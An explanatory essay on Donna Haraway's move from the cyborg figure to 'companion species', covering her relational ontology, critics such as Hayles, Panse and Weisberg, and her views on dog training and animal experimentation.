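# Donna Haraway's turn from cyborgs to companion species, 2003 to 2008

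## Why did Haraway move from cyborgs to companion species?

Donna Haraway is an American historian and theorist of science who writes about how humans live with what is not human. In 1985 she turned the cyborg, a "cybernetic organism" that is part living thing and part machine, into an image for feminist politics. From 2003 she wrote instead about "companion species", her term for kinds of beings that have made each other what they are through a shared history. She introduced the term in *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003), a short book about dogs, and developed it in a longer book, *When Species Meet* (2008).

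Haraway trained as a biologist. In *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (2006), an interview with the sociologist Nicholas Gane, she said she left developmental biology partly because all her cells were dying in the lab. She moved to the group of the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson, whose members read Virginia Woolf and Simone Weil alongside the founding work of information theory. There she came to treat biology as a practice with its own history. On this view, even the "organism" partly depends on how scientists have learned to see it, for instance as a system for dividing up energy.

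The cyborg essay grew out of the same interests. The word "cyborg" dates from 1960, during the space race, when Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline wrote about altering the human body to suit conditions in space. Haraway told Gane that after Ronald Reagan's election, the journal *Socialist Review* asked her and other writers for five pages each on the future of socialist feminism, and that hers grew into a manifesto about people whose lives are inseparable from technology. She argued that three boundaries had broken down: between humans and animals, between organisms and machines, and between the physical and the non-physical. Many of her feminist friends thought the cyborg was simply bad. Haraway knew that it came out of military research and big business, but she took it up because she thought that nobody could stand outside that world and that people inside it could still turn it to other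 ends.

### From the cyborg to the dog

Haraway wrote in 2003 that cyborgs had suited feminist work in the years of Reagan's Star Wars missile-defence programme. By the end of the millennium, she argued, they "could no longer do the work of a proper herding dog", which was to gather up the threads that a critic needs. She explained what had changed only briefly and half jokingly, with a pun on the Bush presidencies and a mention of the politics of carbon. She argued mostly from what dogs have to offer. She thought they "might be better guides through the thickets of technobiopolitics", meaning the combined politics of biology and technology.

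Dogs appealed to Haraway partly because they were never just a human idea. They "are not a projection, nor the realization of an intention", she writes, but a species with a long relationship to human beings. Much of that relationship has been ugly. European conquerors used dogs as weapons in the Americas, and tracking hounds terrorised enslaved people. Haraway objects to treating dogs as furry children, because owners who do so see only themselves in the animal. She calls a better bond "significant otherness", meaning a bond with a being that matters to you and stays different from you.

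Haraway also uses dogs to explain "natureculture", her word for the joint product of biology and history, which she considers inseparable. For example, explaining what happened to the Border Collie takes both genetics and the history of television. Competitive sheepdog trials have shaped the breed's genes since the late nineteenth century. A British television programme then made the dogs famous, and viewers bought them on impulse. Many of these buyers could not give a Border Collie the work it needs, and large numbers of the dogs ended up with rescue volunteers or died in shelters.

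Haraway calls both the cyborg and the dog "figures". In the 2008 book, she describes a figure as a creature of both "imagined possibility" and "fierce and ordinary reality", which makes it more than an illustration of a point. Her own dog, an Australian Shepherd named Cayenne Pepper, is a figure in this sense. Cayenne helps Haraway develop her ideas, and the two also run obstacle courses together in the sport of agility, on Californian land that settlers took from Native people and stocked with sheep.

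Haraway still counted cyborgs as companion species, along with a great many other things. On page 11 of the 2003 edition, she calls them "junior siblings in the much bigger, queer family of companion species". The family is "queer" in that its members need not share a line of descent; Haraway says that her kin networks look more like a trellis than a tree. "Junior" seems to mean young. Haraway told Gane three years later that people have always lived in partnership with other organisms and with tools, but that cyborgs depend on the modern idea of information. She would date them from the late nineteenth century at the earliest, and perhaps only from the Second World War.

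Haraway therefore claims both that cyborgs belong among companion species and that a critic writing in 2003 would learn more from dogs. The first claim could be right even if the second was wrong. Readers who say that she abandoned the cyborg have usually treated the two claims as one.

By 2006 Haraway had another reason, which had more to do with her fellow academics than with dogs. She told Gane that in the 1980s the cyborg was "the despised place", and she had argued that a feminist could and even must stand there. Two decades later nobody despised the cyborg, and theorists looked down instead on the old woman with her little dog, a target of the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari in their chapter on "becoming-animal". Seen this way, the move to dogs repeats the move to cyborgs, since both times Haraway chose something her own side found embarrassing.

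### What the term covers

The expression "companion animal" entered American English in the mid-1970s, Haraway reports. It came from veterinary schools and related research, which also found that having a dog lowers blood pressure. It covers pets, service animals and partners in sport, which people generally don't eat. Companion species are a much larger and odder group. Haraway includes rice, bees, tulips and human gut bacteria, because they have all shaped human life and been changed by it. A species can't be a companion species alone, since "there have to be at least two to make one". The term describes a relationship more than a kind of creature, and Haraway later called the idea behind it "becoming with".

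Haraway chose the word "species" for its ambiguity, and she wants readers to hear four meanings in it at once. In the most familiar meaning, from biology, a species is a biological kind, described in terms of populations, gene flow, variation and selection. Biologists have argued for 150 years over whether species really exist or are only convenient categories, and she wants the word to recall that argument too. She adds that since the cyborg, nobody can define an organism as something free of machinery and code.

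An older meaning of "species" comes from Thomas Aquinas and other followers of Aristotle, who used the word for a logical kind with a defining difference from related kinds. In the standard example, the ability to reason distinguishes human beings from other animals.

The religious meaning of "species" comes from Haraway's Catholic upbringing. Catholics call the consecrated bread and wine of the Mass the two "species", and they believe Christ is really present in both, so the bread is both a sign and the thing it stands for. Haraway left the Church but kept this way of thinking, which partly explains why she refuses to treat dogs only as symbols.

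Haraway, who admits to being "a sucker for dubious etymologies", also connects "species" to money through "specie", which means coin. Drawing on Marx, Freud and the American classicist Norman O. Brown, she links gold to excrement, and both to the American dog world, with its pedigrees, its merchandise and the plastic *New York Times* wrapper she uses to clean up after her own dogs.

The philosophical meaning fits poorly with the others, because Haraway distrusts fixed kinds with defining differences. Gane raised a similar concern, asking her whether the term reinforced the boundaries between species. She said it didn't, but conceded that the 2003 book had not taken the word apart well enough. She told Gane that by "species" she meant the continuing work of sorting beings into kinds, which biotechnology was redoing, rather than a finished list. The breadth of the term is harder to defend.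 In the manifesto she also counts people paired with a landscape as companion species, which makes it difficult to say what the term excludes.

### Away from "posthumanism"

"The reason I go to companion species is to get away from posthumanism," Haraway told Gane. Posthumanism is a loose movement in the humanities that questions the idea of humans as separate from, and superior to, everything else. Haraway questioned it too, and for a while she used the word "posthuman" herself. She gave the word up because it was so easily appropriated by transhumanists, who hope to improve or outgrow the human body through technology. She called talk of downloading human consciousness onto a chip "stupid and silly". The word "species" is harder for transhumanists to appropriate because it classes people as *Homo sapiens*, one evolved animal among others.

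The break was only partial. Haraway described companion species as both allied with posthumanist work and in tension with it, and she granted that many posthumanists had no interest in transhumanism. She also called the cyborg manifesto and the companion species manifesto "bookends" around a single inquiry into relations between beings whose species is in question. That image fits the sentence about siblings much better than it fits the idea of a conversion.

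*When Species Meet* appeared in a series called Posthumanities. Haraway titled the book's first part "We Have Never Been Human", after the French sociologist Bruno Latour's claim that we have never been modern. In *After Species Meet* (2010), a review of the book, the literary scholar Istvan Csicsery-Ronay concluded from this that people who have never been human can hardly be posthuman.

The book covers far more than the pamphlet. Haraway opens by asking "Whom and what do I touch when I touch my dog?" and how "becoming with" can be a practice of becoming worldly. In the first part she writes about the dog economy, laboratory animals, purebred dogs and cloning. The second, "Notes of a Sportswriter's Daughter", is about her disabled father and about training Cayenne for agility. The third, "Tangled Species", covers chickens, eating, and the cameras that researchers attach to marine animals.

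Haraway's first answer to the question about touch starts with a photograph of a burned redwood stump near Santa Cruz that looked like a dog sitting to attention. Her friend James Clifford had taken it. Looking at the picture on her computer, she lists what she is in contact with, much of which would have fit in the cyborg essay: the workers who assembled the electronics, the mines and the waste dumps, the nineteenth-century loggers who cut the tree, and the planning policies that kept developers out of the canyon.

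### Hayles's objection

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who writes about computing, thought that Haraway had turned to other subjects while critics still had a great deal to do on networked media. In *Unfinished Work*, an essay in the same journal issue as the Gane interview, Hayles (2006) agreed that the cyborg had lost its force, but for a different reason. The cyborg still suggested a single being, part human and part machine, acting from one place, and no such being could represent computing once it had spread into networks. She took the word "cognisphere" from Thomas Whalen to describe the internet, the programmable systems that feed into it, and the people involved with both, as a whole in which machines are actors too. In a society like the United States, she wrote, human awareness is only "the tip of a huge pyramid of data flows", most of which run from machine to machine.

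Hayles's picture of the cyborg as a lone hybrid is a little unfair to the 1985 essay, in which Haraway wrote at length about the "scary networks" of the information age. As Haraway told Gane, the cyborg was never about having an implant. But Hayles's point about scale doesn't depend on that picture, since even a reader who remembers the networks may doubt that a figure from 1985 could be used to describe what computing had become twenty years later.

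Csicsery-Ronay took up the objection in 2010. He wrote that the cyborg had been "dissolved" and that Haraway's interest had shifted from networks of command and communication towards "a more encompassing metaphysics of becoming". He argued that human political decisions meanwhile "increasingly place power over life in nonliving systems", and he expected many of the most important decisions about animals to come from machines, which have far less in common with animals than people do. If he is right, even somebody who cares only about animals needs a theory of computing. This objection is harder for Haraway to dismiss than Hayles's version because it starts from her own concern with animals.

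Haraway had already given part of the answer in 2003, when she wrote that cyborgs "fit within the taxon of companion species" and raise all the questions of history, politics and ethics that dogs do. She also asks, in passing, what should become of discarded computers. Hayles knew Haraway's position, and quotes the passage in which she calls cyborgs and companion species "hardly polar opposites". So "dissolved" is too strong, because the idea of companion species does not exclude networked machines.

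Haraway placed cyborgs in the family of companion species, but she wrote much less about them than about animals. The 2003 manifesto is overwhelmingly about dogs, and in *When Species Meet* machines tend to appear in connection with animals, as cameras on whales or databases of dog genes. Haraway hardly disputes this. She told Gane that the cyborg was now one of her figures "but not the dominant one", and in the manifesto she had cheerfully admitted that a middle-aged woman doing agility with her dog was "no match for the automated warriors" as a subject for philosophy. Hayles's objection therefore holds as a complaint about where Haraway put her effort. The best defence is Haraway's remark to Gane, about scholarly work in general, that "nobody does it all". That is a fair defence of one writer's choice of subject, but other people would still have to do the work that Hayles described.

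## What does "becoming with" claim?

Haraway groups dogs, bees and gut bacteria together because each became what it is through its relations with others. "Beings do not preexist their relatings," she wrote in 2003. By 2008 she had reworded this as "The partners do not precede the meeting", and she called a close variant one of the "mantras of companion species". She also concludes that anyone studying dogs and people should start from the relation between them, which she calls "the smallest possible unit of analysis" in the manifesto. In the later book she replaces "unit" with "patterns", explaining in a note that "unit" wrongly suggests an ultimate atom.

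Haraway holds that when a woman and a dog meet, both are results of meetings, including this one, and that the process never finishes. On the ordinary view, the woman and the dog exist first and then meet. Philosophers call Haraway's kind of theory a relational ontology, an account of what exists in which relations come before the things they relate, or arise together with them. Haraway adapted the phrase "becoming with" from the Belgian philosopher Vinciane Despret, who had written about the zoologist Konrad Lorenz and his jackdaws. Despret suggested that Lorenz became a "jackdaw-with-human" as much as the bird became a "human-with-jackdaw".

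The slogans could mean at least three things. One is that beings influence each other, which hardly anyone denies. Another is that some beings can't develop properly without certain others, which biologists can test. A third is that beings don't exist apart from their relations, so there is no dog and no woman before they meet. Haraway's wording suggests the third, but most of her examples are about influence and development.

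### Whitehead, Strathern and Margulis

The claim about existence owes most to Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician and philosopher who thought that the world consists of events rather than lasting things. Each event makes itself out of others by taking hold of them, a process Whitehead called "prehension". Through their prehensions, Haraway writes, "beings constitute each other and themselves". She also borrows his warning about "misplaced concreteness", the mistake of treating a handy abstraction as a thing in the world. Her examples are "nature" and "culture". She thinks people make this mistake when they explain a dog entirely by its biology or entirely by culture.

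In Whitehead's system, an event takes up events that are already over, so later things depend on earlier ones. Haraway's one change was to have beings reach into each other, so that each makes the other. It is much harder to see how two things could do this when neither existed beforehand than to see how something new could come out of older things.

Haraway took the phrase "partial connections" from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who studied Papua New Guinea and English ideas of kinship. It describes patterns in which the participants are neither wholes nor parts. A woman and a dog who compete together, for example, are neither self-contained units nor components of one larger creature. Haraway says this is what she means by significant otherness. Strathern's idea therefore counts against any reading in which the partners merge.

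Haraway took the physical version of "becoming with" from the biologist Lynn Margulis. Margulis argued that cells with a nucleus, the kind that make up every plant and animal, began when different bacteria joined together. This process is called symbiogenesis, the making of new organisms through symbiosis. In *Acquiring Genomes*, Margulis and her son Dorion Sagan extended the argument to the origin of new species, a theory Haraway calls controversial. In Haraway's summary, creatures eat other creatures but can only partly digest them, and some of what stays undigested becomes part of a new and more complicated living thing.

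Haraway objected to one of Margulis's terms, "autopoiesis", or self-making, which Margulis had taken up for the way a living cell maintains itself and its boundary. Haraway preferred the view of the developmental biologist Scott Gilbert that nothing in the living world makes itself. Gilbert studies how an embryo's tissues shape one another by exchanging signals, a process Haraway had also worked on as a graduate student at Yale. He told her that Margulis had concentrated on adult organisms and that he wanted to extend the idea to embryos, because it would then follow that "we were 'never' individuals".

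### Squid, guts and a creature with five genomes

Haraway's favourite case is a small squid, *Euprymna scolopes*, which houses glowing *Vibrio* bacteria in its light organ. She takes the details from the biologist Margaret McFall-Ngai. A young squid lacks the finished sacs in which an adult keeps its bacteria. The bacteria first have to infect the squid, which sets off the developmental changes that produce the sacs.

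This is good evidence that one species can need another to develop. It doesn't show that the squid has no existence apart from the bacteria, because the squid must exist before they can infect it. In 2003 Haraway wrote that the bacteria colonise the embryo, but in 2008 she wrote that they infect the juvenile, which is already a squid.

Her human example also concerns development. She reports that gut tissue cannot develop normally unless bacteria colonise it, but a gut that develops badly without its bacteria is still a gut.

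*Mixotricha paradoxa* is a harder case. It lives in the hind gut of an Australian termite, where it helps to break down wood. It is about half a millimetre long, just visible to the naked eye. Under a weak microscope it looks like a single cell covered in fine hairs, but an electron microscope shows that the hairs are hundreds of thousands of corkscrew-shaped bacteria called spirochetes. Their movements push it along, while four whip-like flagella at the front steer. It is made up of one cell with a nucleus and four kinds of bacteria, and has five genomes.

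It is hard to say how many organisms there are here, and Haraway enjoys that difficulty. If *Mixotricha* names the whole assembly, the creature does not exist apart from the relations among its members. But biologists can tell the members apart and count their genomes. The case shows that an individual can be a partnership, which is surprising and important, but it leaves open whether the partners are relations too.

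Haraway also writes that only about a tenth of the cells in her body contain human genomes and the rest contain those of bacteria, fungi and other small organisms, so she is "vastly outnumbered". That was the usual figure in 2008, but it was wrong. *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells in the Body* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) estimates that a 70-kilogram man has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, which is close to one for one. The bacteria weigh about 200 grams in total. The review *All That Glitters Ain’t Gold* traces the old ratio to a rough calculation from the 1970s, which assumed that bacteria were packed evenly along the whole gut, when most live in the colon.

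Haraway's wording is partly defensible because she refers to cells that contain genomes. About 90 per cent of the human cells in the new count belong to the blood-forming line, and most of those are red blood cells, which have no nucleus and so no genome of the kind she means. Among cells that do have a genome, the human ones are a small minority. But her argument depends very little on the ratio, and the gut example would hold even if bacteria were a tenth as common. A body could carry a huge number of bacteria that did nothing for it, and Haraway says that some of hers are only "hitching a ride".

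She also relied on recent science about dogs. In 2003 she reported that dogs seemed to have emerged first in East Asia, between 50,000 and 15,000 years ago, and then spread wherever people went. She was summarizing unsettled research, and did so cautiously. She notes that a laboratory had proposed a date of 150,000 years ago as recently as 1997, and that other geneticists had since rejected it. The place of origin is still disputed, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

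Haraway's claim depends on how wolves became dogs. In the account she favours, some wolves began to feed on the rubbish around human camps. Those that could bear to stay near people ate better, and over many generations their descendants became less quick to flee and easier to socialise as puppies. People later influenced the process by feeding some animals and killing others. Haraway likes this account partly because the dogs acted first. She adds that it would be a mistake to call the changes in dogs biological and the changes in people, such as the beginnings of herding, merely cultural. She suspects that human genomes carry traces of diseases caught from dogs, but she doubts the theory that dogs took over smelling and listening and so freed the human face and throat for speech. All of this describes mutual influence, over a very long time, between wolves and people who already existed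 when it began.

### Marco and the remote-controlled puppy

The same thing can happen in six weeks. When Cayenne was twelve weeks old, Haraway gave her six-year-old godson Marco a course of puppy-training lessons for Christmas. Every Tuesday she took him and Cayenne to class. Cayenne soon learned to sit on command. Marco treated her like a remote-controlled toy truck, pressing an imaginary button and watching her obey.

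Marco was also learning karate, and he loved bowing to his partner and looking him in the eye. So Haraway told him that Cayenne was his partner in a martial art called obedience, and that he could not ask the dog to sit until he had taught her to calm down, hold still and look at him. Haraway believes that over the next six weeks he began to turn into a dog trainer, and that he and Cayenne became significant others to each other. Two years later she looked out of the kitchen window and saw them running a line of twelve weave poles, one of the hardest obstacles in agility, with nobody else around.

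The story of Marco and Cayenne is charming, and a fair example of what Haraway means. The boy and the puppy both changed, and neither could have made those changes alone. But the slogan that partners do not precede their meeting gets some of its plausibility from the word "partner", since nobody is a partner before there is a partnership. Marco existed before he met Cayenne, though he was not yet a dog trainer.

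Haraway accepts that the two sides are unequal. She calls equality "a literally deadly game in dogland" and illustrates the point with *Ruff Love*, a 2002 booklet by the agility teacher Susan Garrett. Garrett's method is extremely strict, though it uses rewards and no physical punishment. For a few months the dog stays in a crate or on a loose leash attached to its owner. It may not play with other dogs, chase squirrels or climb on the sofa until it has earned the right by responding to commands nearly every time. The owner has to become the source of everything the dog enjoys.

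Garrett also gives owners duties. They must list what their dog actually likes, learn to play in ways it enjoys, and record how often it gets each task right. Haraway found this last rule the most useful, because dog owners lie to themselves. She had never read a manual more committed to "near total control", and she compares it to the management theories of corporate America, but she lends her copy to friends. She argues that the dogs gain a real if limited freedom, since a well-trained dog can live safely in a city with very little restraint.

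Haraway's own trouble with Cayenne shows how the two kinds of duty fit together. The A-frame is a steep ramp with a yellow strip at the bottom, and a dog that jumps over the strip loses points. Cayenne kept jumping over it, and the pair stayed in the novice class for more than two years. Haraway eventually accepted that her own inconsistent signals were at fault, and she retrained both herself and the dog with a friend's help. Although both had needed to learn, only Cayenne was crated for a mistake. When she next broke the rule in competition, Haraway led her off the course without a word or a glance and shut her in her crate. Cayenne then performed the obstacle correctly for a year.

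### The dog that was a tree stump

"Jim's dog", the burned redwood stump that James Clifford photographed, is the example that best fits the claim about existence. Charcoal, moss, ferns and fallen needles made up its body, and a bay laurel seedling was its tail. The dog lasted only one season, because by the next winter the shapes and the light had changed.

Haraway traces several histories behind the dog-shaped stump. A fire started by the loggers or by lightning shaped what was left of the tree. The policy that kept houses out of the canyon also left room for cougars, so she puts her real dogs back on the leash there. She also includes the digital camera and email that brought her the picture, and the primate eyes behind both, which are good at colour and sharp detail. Clifford had never taken much interest in dogs, and she thinks he saw this one because his friend talked about little else.

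The claim about existence is true of Jim's dog, which would not have existed without somebody to see it in a certain light. But it is true because Jim's dog is an image, and Haraway had insisted in 2003 that dogs "are not a projection". Cayenne is still a dog when nobody is looking. The stump also existed without Clifford, and so did the loggers, who did their work a century before the photograph. The picture depends on the people and things that made it possible, not the other way round.

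### Does anything exist before it meets something else?

Haraway's reply to all these remarks about who was there first is that no living thing made itself, however far back one looks. She draws on an old joke in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on "all the way down". The squid was there before its bacteria, but earlier relations had made the squid. The bacteria that merged into the first complex cells also had histories of their own.

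This is right, and it is probably the most valuable part of the theory. It shows that every living being comes out of relations, but not that a being starts to exist only when its next relation begins. A woman who owes her existence to her parents, for example, already exists when she meets a new friend.

Haraway comes close to agreeing when she discusses Barbara Smuts, who studied baboons in Kenya in the 1970s. Smuts's teachers had told her to behave like a rock so that the animals would ignore her, but the baboons kept staring at her. She made progress only when she copied their manners. They then treated her as somebody who would move away if they gave her a dirty look. Haraway writes that in such encounters all the actors become who they are "not from scratch, not ex nihilo", but with everything they bring from their separate pasts. So they existed beforehand but had not finished becoming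 what they are.

Evidence that both partners changed has to come from each case. Smuts thought she had changed almost everything about the way she moved, while the baboons "remained themselves". Haraway suspects that the baboons changed too, and that people would see it if they knew how to look. She may be right, but she gives no observation to support it.

### Panse's objection

Panse (2022), in *There are no extinctions in relations without bodies*, objects that if relations came first, as Haraway claims, it would be hard to explain how one being can wrong another. "The violated do not exist because they have been violated," she writes. She argues that violence needs a body that something else damages from outside, relying on the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who held that only an external cause can destroy a thing. Haraway often describes relations as "intra-actions", the physicist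 Karen Barad's word for relations that produce the things they relate. If everything is an intra-action, Panse argues, there is no outside for an attack to come from, and nobody who was already there to be attacked.

Panse makes the same argument about extinction. One species is wiping out many others, and she thinks it is false as well as unfeeling to describe this as species shaping one another. She also objects that Haraway treats relations as good in themselves. Haraway says touch makes people responsible, but Panse objects that a rapist also does harm through touch.

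Becoming with can be something that the powerful do to the weak, so the charge that Haraway thinks all relations are good is mistaken. In the manifesto she says that the history of dogs and people is full of cruelty and waste, and in *When Species Meet* she applies the phrase "becoming with" to a case of abuse. Scientists working for the apartheid government in South Africa imported wolves from North America and crossed them with dogs, hoping to breed animals that could hunt down "insurgents". The hybrids were hard to train and too willing to defer to their handlers. After apartheid ended, frightened householders began buying the animals, and thousands of wolves and hybrids ended up with nowhere to go. Haraway describes them as "forced into 'becoming with' a scientific racial state apparatus".

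Her answer to the deeper charge is in a note about Deleuze and Guattari, whose contempt for pets annoyed her. "Individuals actually matter," she writes, although they are not the only kind of grouping that does. She adds that if worrying about the suffering of actual living beings makes her an uncritical humanist, she will run from whoever says so. An individual can be the product of countless relations and still be a definite creature that a new relation can injure, just as parents can harm a child they made.

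This reply works, but it commits Haraway to the milder version of her thesis, because the wolves had to exist before the scientists could force them into anything. "The partners do not precede the meeting" denies that if taken literally, and Panse is right to reject the literal reading. Part of Panse's complaint about tone also still holds. Haraway usually describes a relation as a dance, which suits an agility course much better than a breeding station for police dogs.

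## What does it imply for how animals should be treated?

People who breed dogs to hunt down other people wrong those people. Whether they also wrong the dogs depends on whether dogs have moral standing, meaning that how they are treated matters for their own sake. A car has no moral standing, so somebody who smashes one wrongs only the owner. Immanuel Kant held a similar view of animals. He thought people should avoid cruelty to them because it damages the cruel person's own humanity. Haraway calls this argument his "scandalous best effort" on the topic.

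The usual way to argue for an animal's moral standing is to show that it has some morally relevant property. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed the capacity to suffer. On this view, pain is bad for whoever feels it, so hurting a dog for no good reason wrongs the dog, regardless of who owns it or whether anyone is fond of it. A relational approach holds that moral standing arises from how beings relate to one another. Haraway's ideas seem to suit this approach, but she doesn't set out a theory of moral standing. Readers have to piece one together from what she writes about dog trainers, a philosopher's cat and guinea pigs in a novel.

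### What a trained dog can claim

Haraway owes much of her thinking about rights to Vicki Hearne, an animal trainer and philosopher of language who died in 2001. Hearne fiercely opposed the animal rights movement, which she attacked in *Harper's* in 1991. According to Haraway's manifesto, Hearne took from Aristotle the idea that animals are happy when they strive for something and get it right. Trainers use the word "talent" for the abilities an animal has to work with, and much of a dog's talent comes out only in training with a person.

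Hearne believed that rights come from committed relationships, not from the category a creature belongs to. A dog in training gains rights in a particular human, such as the right to demand attention, respect and a response. Possession is mutual; as Haraway puts it, "If I have a dog, my dog has a human." The owner therefore has to learn to obey the dog as well as command it.

Hearne also rejected ranking animals by mental ability and granting them privileges accordingly. Haraway agrees, and research she mentions elsewhere in the manifesto helps show why. The ranking would depend on who chose the test. When a person points to hidden food, dogs follow the hint much better than wolves or chimpanzees do, although Haraway considers wolves and chimpanzees generally more brilliant.

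Haraway didn't accept everything Hearne taught. She had converted to training with clickers and liver treats, and was horrified by Hearne's defense of an older, military style that used leash jerks and ear pinches.

Hearne was right that training creates obligations. A handler who has spent two years teaching a dog to trust her signals owes that dog things she doesn't owe the dog next door. But if all rights began this way, a stray would have no rights against anybody, and an owner could avoid these obligations by never training the dog. Haraway does not seem to want that result. She writes that people owe companion animals much more than relief from suffering, which suggests that they owe them at least that relief before any training begins.

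### Unconditional love

Many Americans believe that dogs give "unconditional love", and they love their dogs as children in return. Haraway thinks both habits are abusive. A dog whose place in the home depends on affection may lose that place when its owner's affection fades, or when the dog does not adore its owner as expected. Treating dogs as children also puts real children at risk of bites, and people then kill the dogs that bite.

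Haraway's example of a better love is *My Dog Tulip* (1956), the English writer J. R. Ackerley's book about his German Shepherd. Ackerley suspected he was not Tulip's ideal companion, just as she was not his. He tried to find out what she wanted and get it for her, which included a long, comic search for a suitable mate.

Haraway also learned from people who work with dogs and seldom talk about love. Linda Weisser, who had bred Great Pyrenees for more than thirty years, told her about livestock owners who value their guardian dogs for their work, whether or not they love them. The novelist Donald McCaig, who competes with Border Collies, puts working sheepdogs somewhere between "livestock" and "co-worker". Haraway likes this arrangement because the dog's life doesn't depend on a human fantasy. As she admits, it does depend on the dog's skill and on a rural economy that still needs sheepdogs,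 so a dog that goes lame may be safer with a sentimental owner.

### Derrida's cat

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida described feeling ashamed when his cat looked at him as he stood naked in his bathroom. He insisted that she was a real cat, not a symbol. He then attacked the long philosophical tradition which holds that only humans can respond, while animals merely react, as machines do.

Haraway admires the argument but thinks Derrida neglected the cat. He never asked what the cat was doing or feeling, or what she might have been offering him by looking at him. He could have read the scientists who study how cats behave with people, or just greeted her properly. Haraway writes that "shame trumped curiosity", and that by the end of the morning Derrida knew no more about his cat than at the start.

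Derrida had taken up Bentham's question of whether animals can suffer. Haraway agrees that the question is important but denies that it is decisive, because it leads mainly to pity. She would also ask whether animals can play or work, and whether a philosopher can learn to play with a particular cat. Csicsery-Ronay contrasts Derrida's passive cat, which suffers or looks on, with Haraway's active dogs, which work, compete and enjoy themselves.

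This is an improvement if the aim is to find out what would be good for a cat. Someone who asked only about pain might leave a healthy cat in an empty room. But the answer to Bentham's question gives people a reason to care about a cat that is too ill or frightened to play with anyone.

### Guinea pigs and tsetse flies

Haraway's hardest chapter concerns laboratory animals, and she begins it with Nancy Farmer's young adult novel *A Girl Named Disaster*. At a small research station in Zimbabwe around 1980, scientists are studying sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies spread. They hold guinea pigs in tight baskets, shave them, paint their skin with poisons that might harm the flies, and let the flies feed. Baba Joseph, the old man who looks after the guinea pigs, agrees with a girl that this is cruel, but says it may one day save the cattle. Then he puts his own arm into a cage of flies. He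 wants to learn what the guinea pigs are suffering, and he hopes God may forgive him for causing pain if he shares it.

Haraway calls this "sharing suffering". Baba Joseph's bites matter to her because they teach him what the guinea pigs go through, so that he can do whatever is possible about it. She doesn't mean that experimenters should inflict their animals' injuries on themselves. In a real laboratory, she says, the staff must make sure that the suffering is "minimal, necessary, and consequential", and must stop the work if they can't. They should accept slower results and higher costs for better care. She would like rats and mice to have chances to learn new things, and she would make researchers pass a test in reward-based training before getting a project approved.

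Some of Haraway's suggestions go beyond what good science needs. At the University of North Carolina in the mid-twentieth century, researchers used dogs with haemophilia to study the human disease, and they had to nurse the dogs as patients before they could learn anything from them. Haraway asks whether such a laboratory could also use fewer dogs, or invite people with haemophilia to help look after them. In her view, the researchers would also have to keep asking whether the experiments should continue at all.

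Haraway's friend Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi read the chapter in manuscript and asked how Haraway would answer someone who said, "You killed the animals. Defend yourself." Haraway answered that she would defend some killing, in particular conditions, because of the greater good it did, but added, "And no, that is never enough." She compared this with abortion, which she thought feminists had been forced to defend in the language of rational choice, although they knew that this language left a good deal out.

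Reasons are never enough, in her view, because she replaces "Thou shalt not kill" with "Thou shalt not make killable". She argues that nobody can live without causing some deaths, though vegans come closest. For her, the great wrong is to sort the world into beings whose deaths count and beings that people may kill without a second thought. She follows Derrida in thinking that this sorting has made the vast modern slaughter of animals possible, and she says that doing the same to human beings is the definition of genocide. Irni (2023), in *Fostering Feminist Politics of Veganism*, takes the new commandment to mean that people must justify each killing in its own circumstances and may not rely on a label such as "vermin".

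Haraway finds an example in J. M. Coetzee's novel *Disgrace*, in which David Lurie, a disgraced professor, helps a woman who puts down unwanted dogs. At the end he brings her a dog he has grown close to and could have kept alive a little longer. Haraway respects him because he stays with the dog and doesn't console himself with talk of humane killing.

Haraway's commandment takes away a common excuse, but it isn't enough to decide which experiments to allow. Two careful scientists could both feel the wickedness of what they were doing and still disagree about the same project. The rule that suffering must be minimal and necessary would help more with that decision, and it depends on the property Bentham named, the capacity to suffer. Researchers who follow the rule need to know which animals can suffer, yet Haraway mocks the attempt to work out which ones fall "below the radar of sentience",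 meaning the capacity to feel.

### Flourishing

Haraway's core value is "flourishing", a term she takes from the environmental feminist Chris Cuomo. Cuomo starts from a commitment to the well-being of "individuals, species, and communities". For Haraway, relieving suffering is only one part of flourishing.

Weisser's work for the Great Pyrenees shows what Haraway has in mind. The breed is prone to hip dysplasia, a partly inherited malformation of the joint. Breeders could have their dogs' hips X-rayed and graded, but the best-known registry was voluntary and kept its results closed, so nobody could look up the faults in another breeder's dogs. Often a dog's littermates, aunts and uncles had no records. Weisser and another breeder, Catherine de la Cruz, urged their colleagues to use an open registry instead, although breeders who disclosed problems risked criticism and even ostracism.

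Csicsery-Ronay objects that flourishing is too abstract to be of much practical use until Haraway confronts it with the killing she accepts. But the concept is enough to settle some cases. Haraway reports that the biologists her husband, Rusten Hogness, interviewed for a radio programme all opposed human cloning because the children would very likely be damaged. We don't need a more precise theory to see that such children would not flourish.

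But the idea gives little help when the interests of an individual and its breed conflict. Weisser recommends killing any dog that has bitten a child, partly to protect the breed's reputation and the lives of other dogs. This may be good for Great Pyrenees in general, but not for the dog that is killed. Cuomo's formula includes both individuals and breeds without ranking them, so Csicsery-Ronay's objection still holds for the decisions he had in mind.

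### The case for liberation

Scholars who want to end the human use of animals have been much harsher. Zipporah Weisberg, whom Irni quotes, wrote in 2009 that *When Species Meet* offers "ideological cover" for animal experiments, dog breeding, hunting and killing for food. Carol Adams, a vegan feminist, compared Haraway to the sheepdogs she celebrates, saying that Haraway guards the assumption that livestock are there to be eaten, much as the dogs guard the livestock.

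Weisberg's best argument is that Baba Joseph may win forgiveness by sharing the guinea pigs' suffering, but they stay in their baskets, though he could have set them free. Haraway also suggests that laboratory animals are "workers" with some freedom, because experiments fail when they don't cooperate. Weisberg is scathing about this, and an animal with its head locked in a frame can hardly withhold its labour. A rule that those who kill must never feel comfortable about it addresses the killers' feelings and doesn't help the animals.

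Haraway partly answers this, because she wants discomfort to change what people do. In the same chapter she says that many kinds of experiment should not continue under any conditions, and that society should take apes out of laboratories and raise taxes to pay for their care. She calls industrial farms "death camps". She never claims that sharing the pain excuses inflicting it, and she keeps Baba Joseph's word for it, "wicked". Freeing the guinea pigs would not have helped the cattle, which were also dying.

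Haraway has more trouble explaining why guinea pigs should be the ones to suffer. Most defenders of animal research would reply that humans have higher mental powers or that human good matters more. She rejects both replies, and her chapter gives no other reason for experimenting on guinea pigs rather than on people who can't consent.

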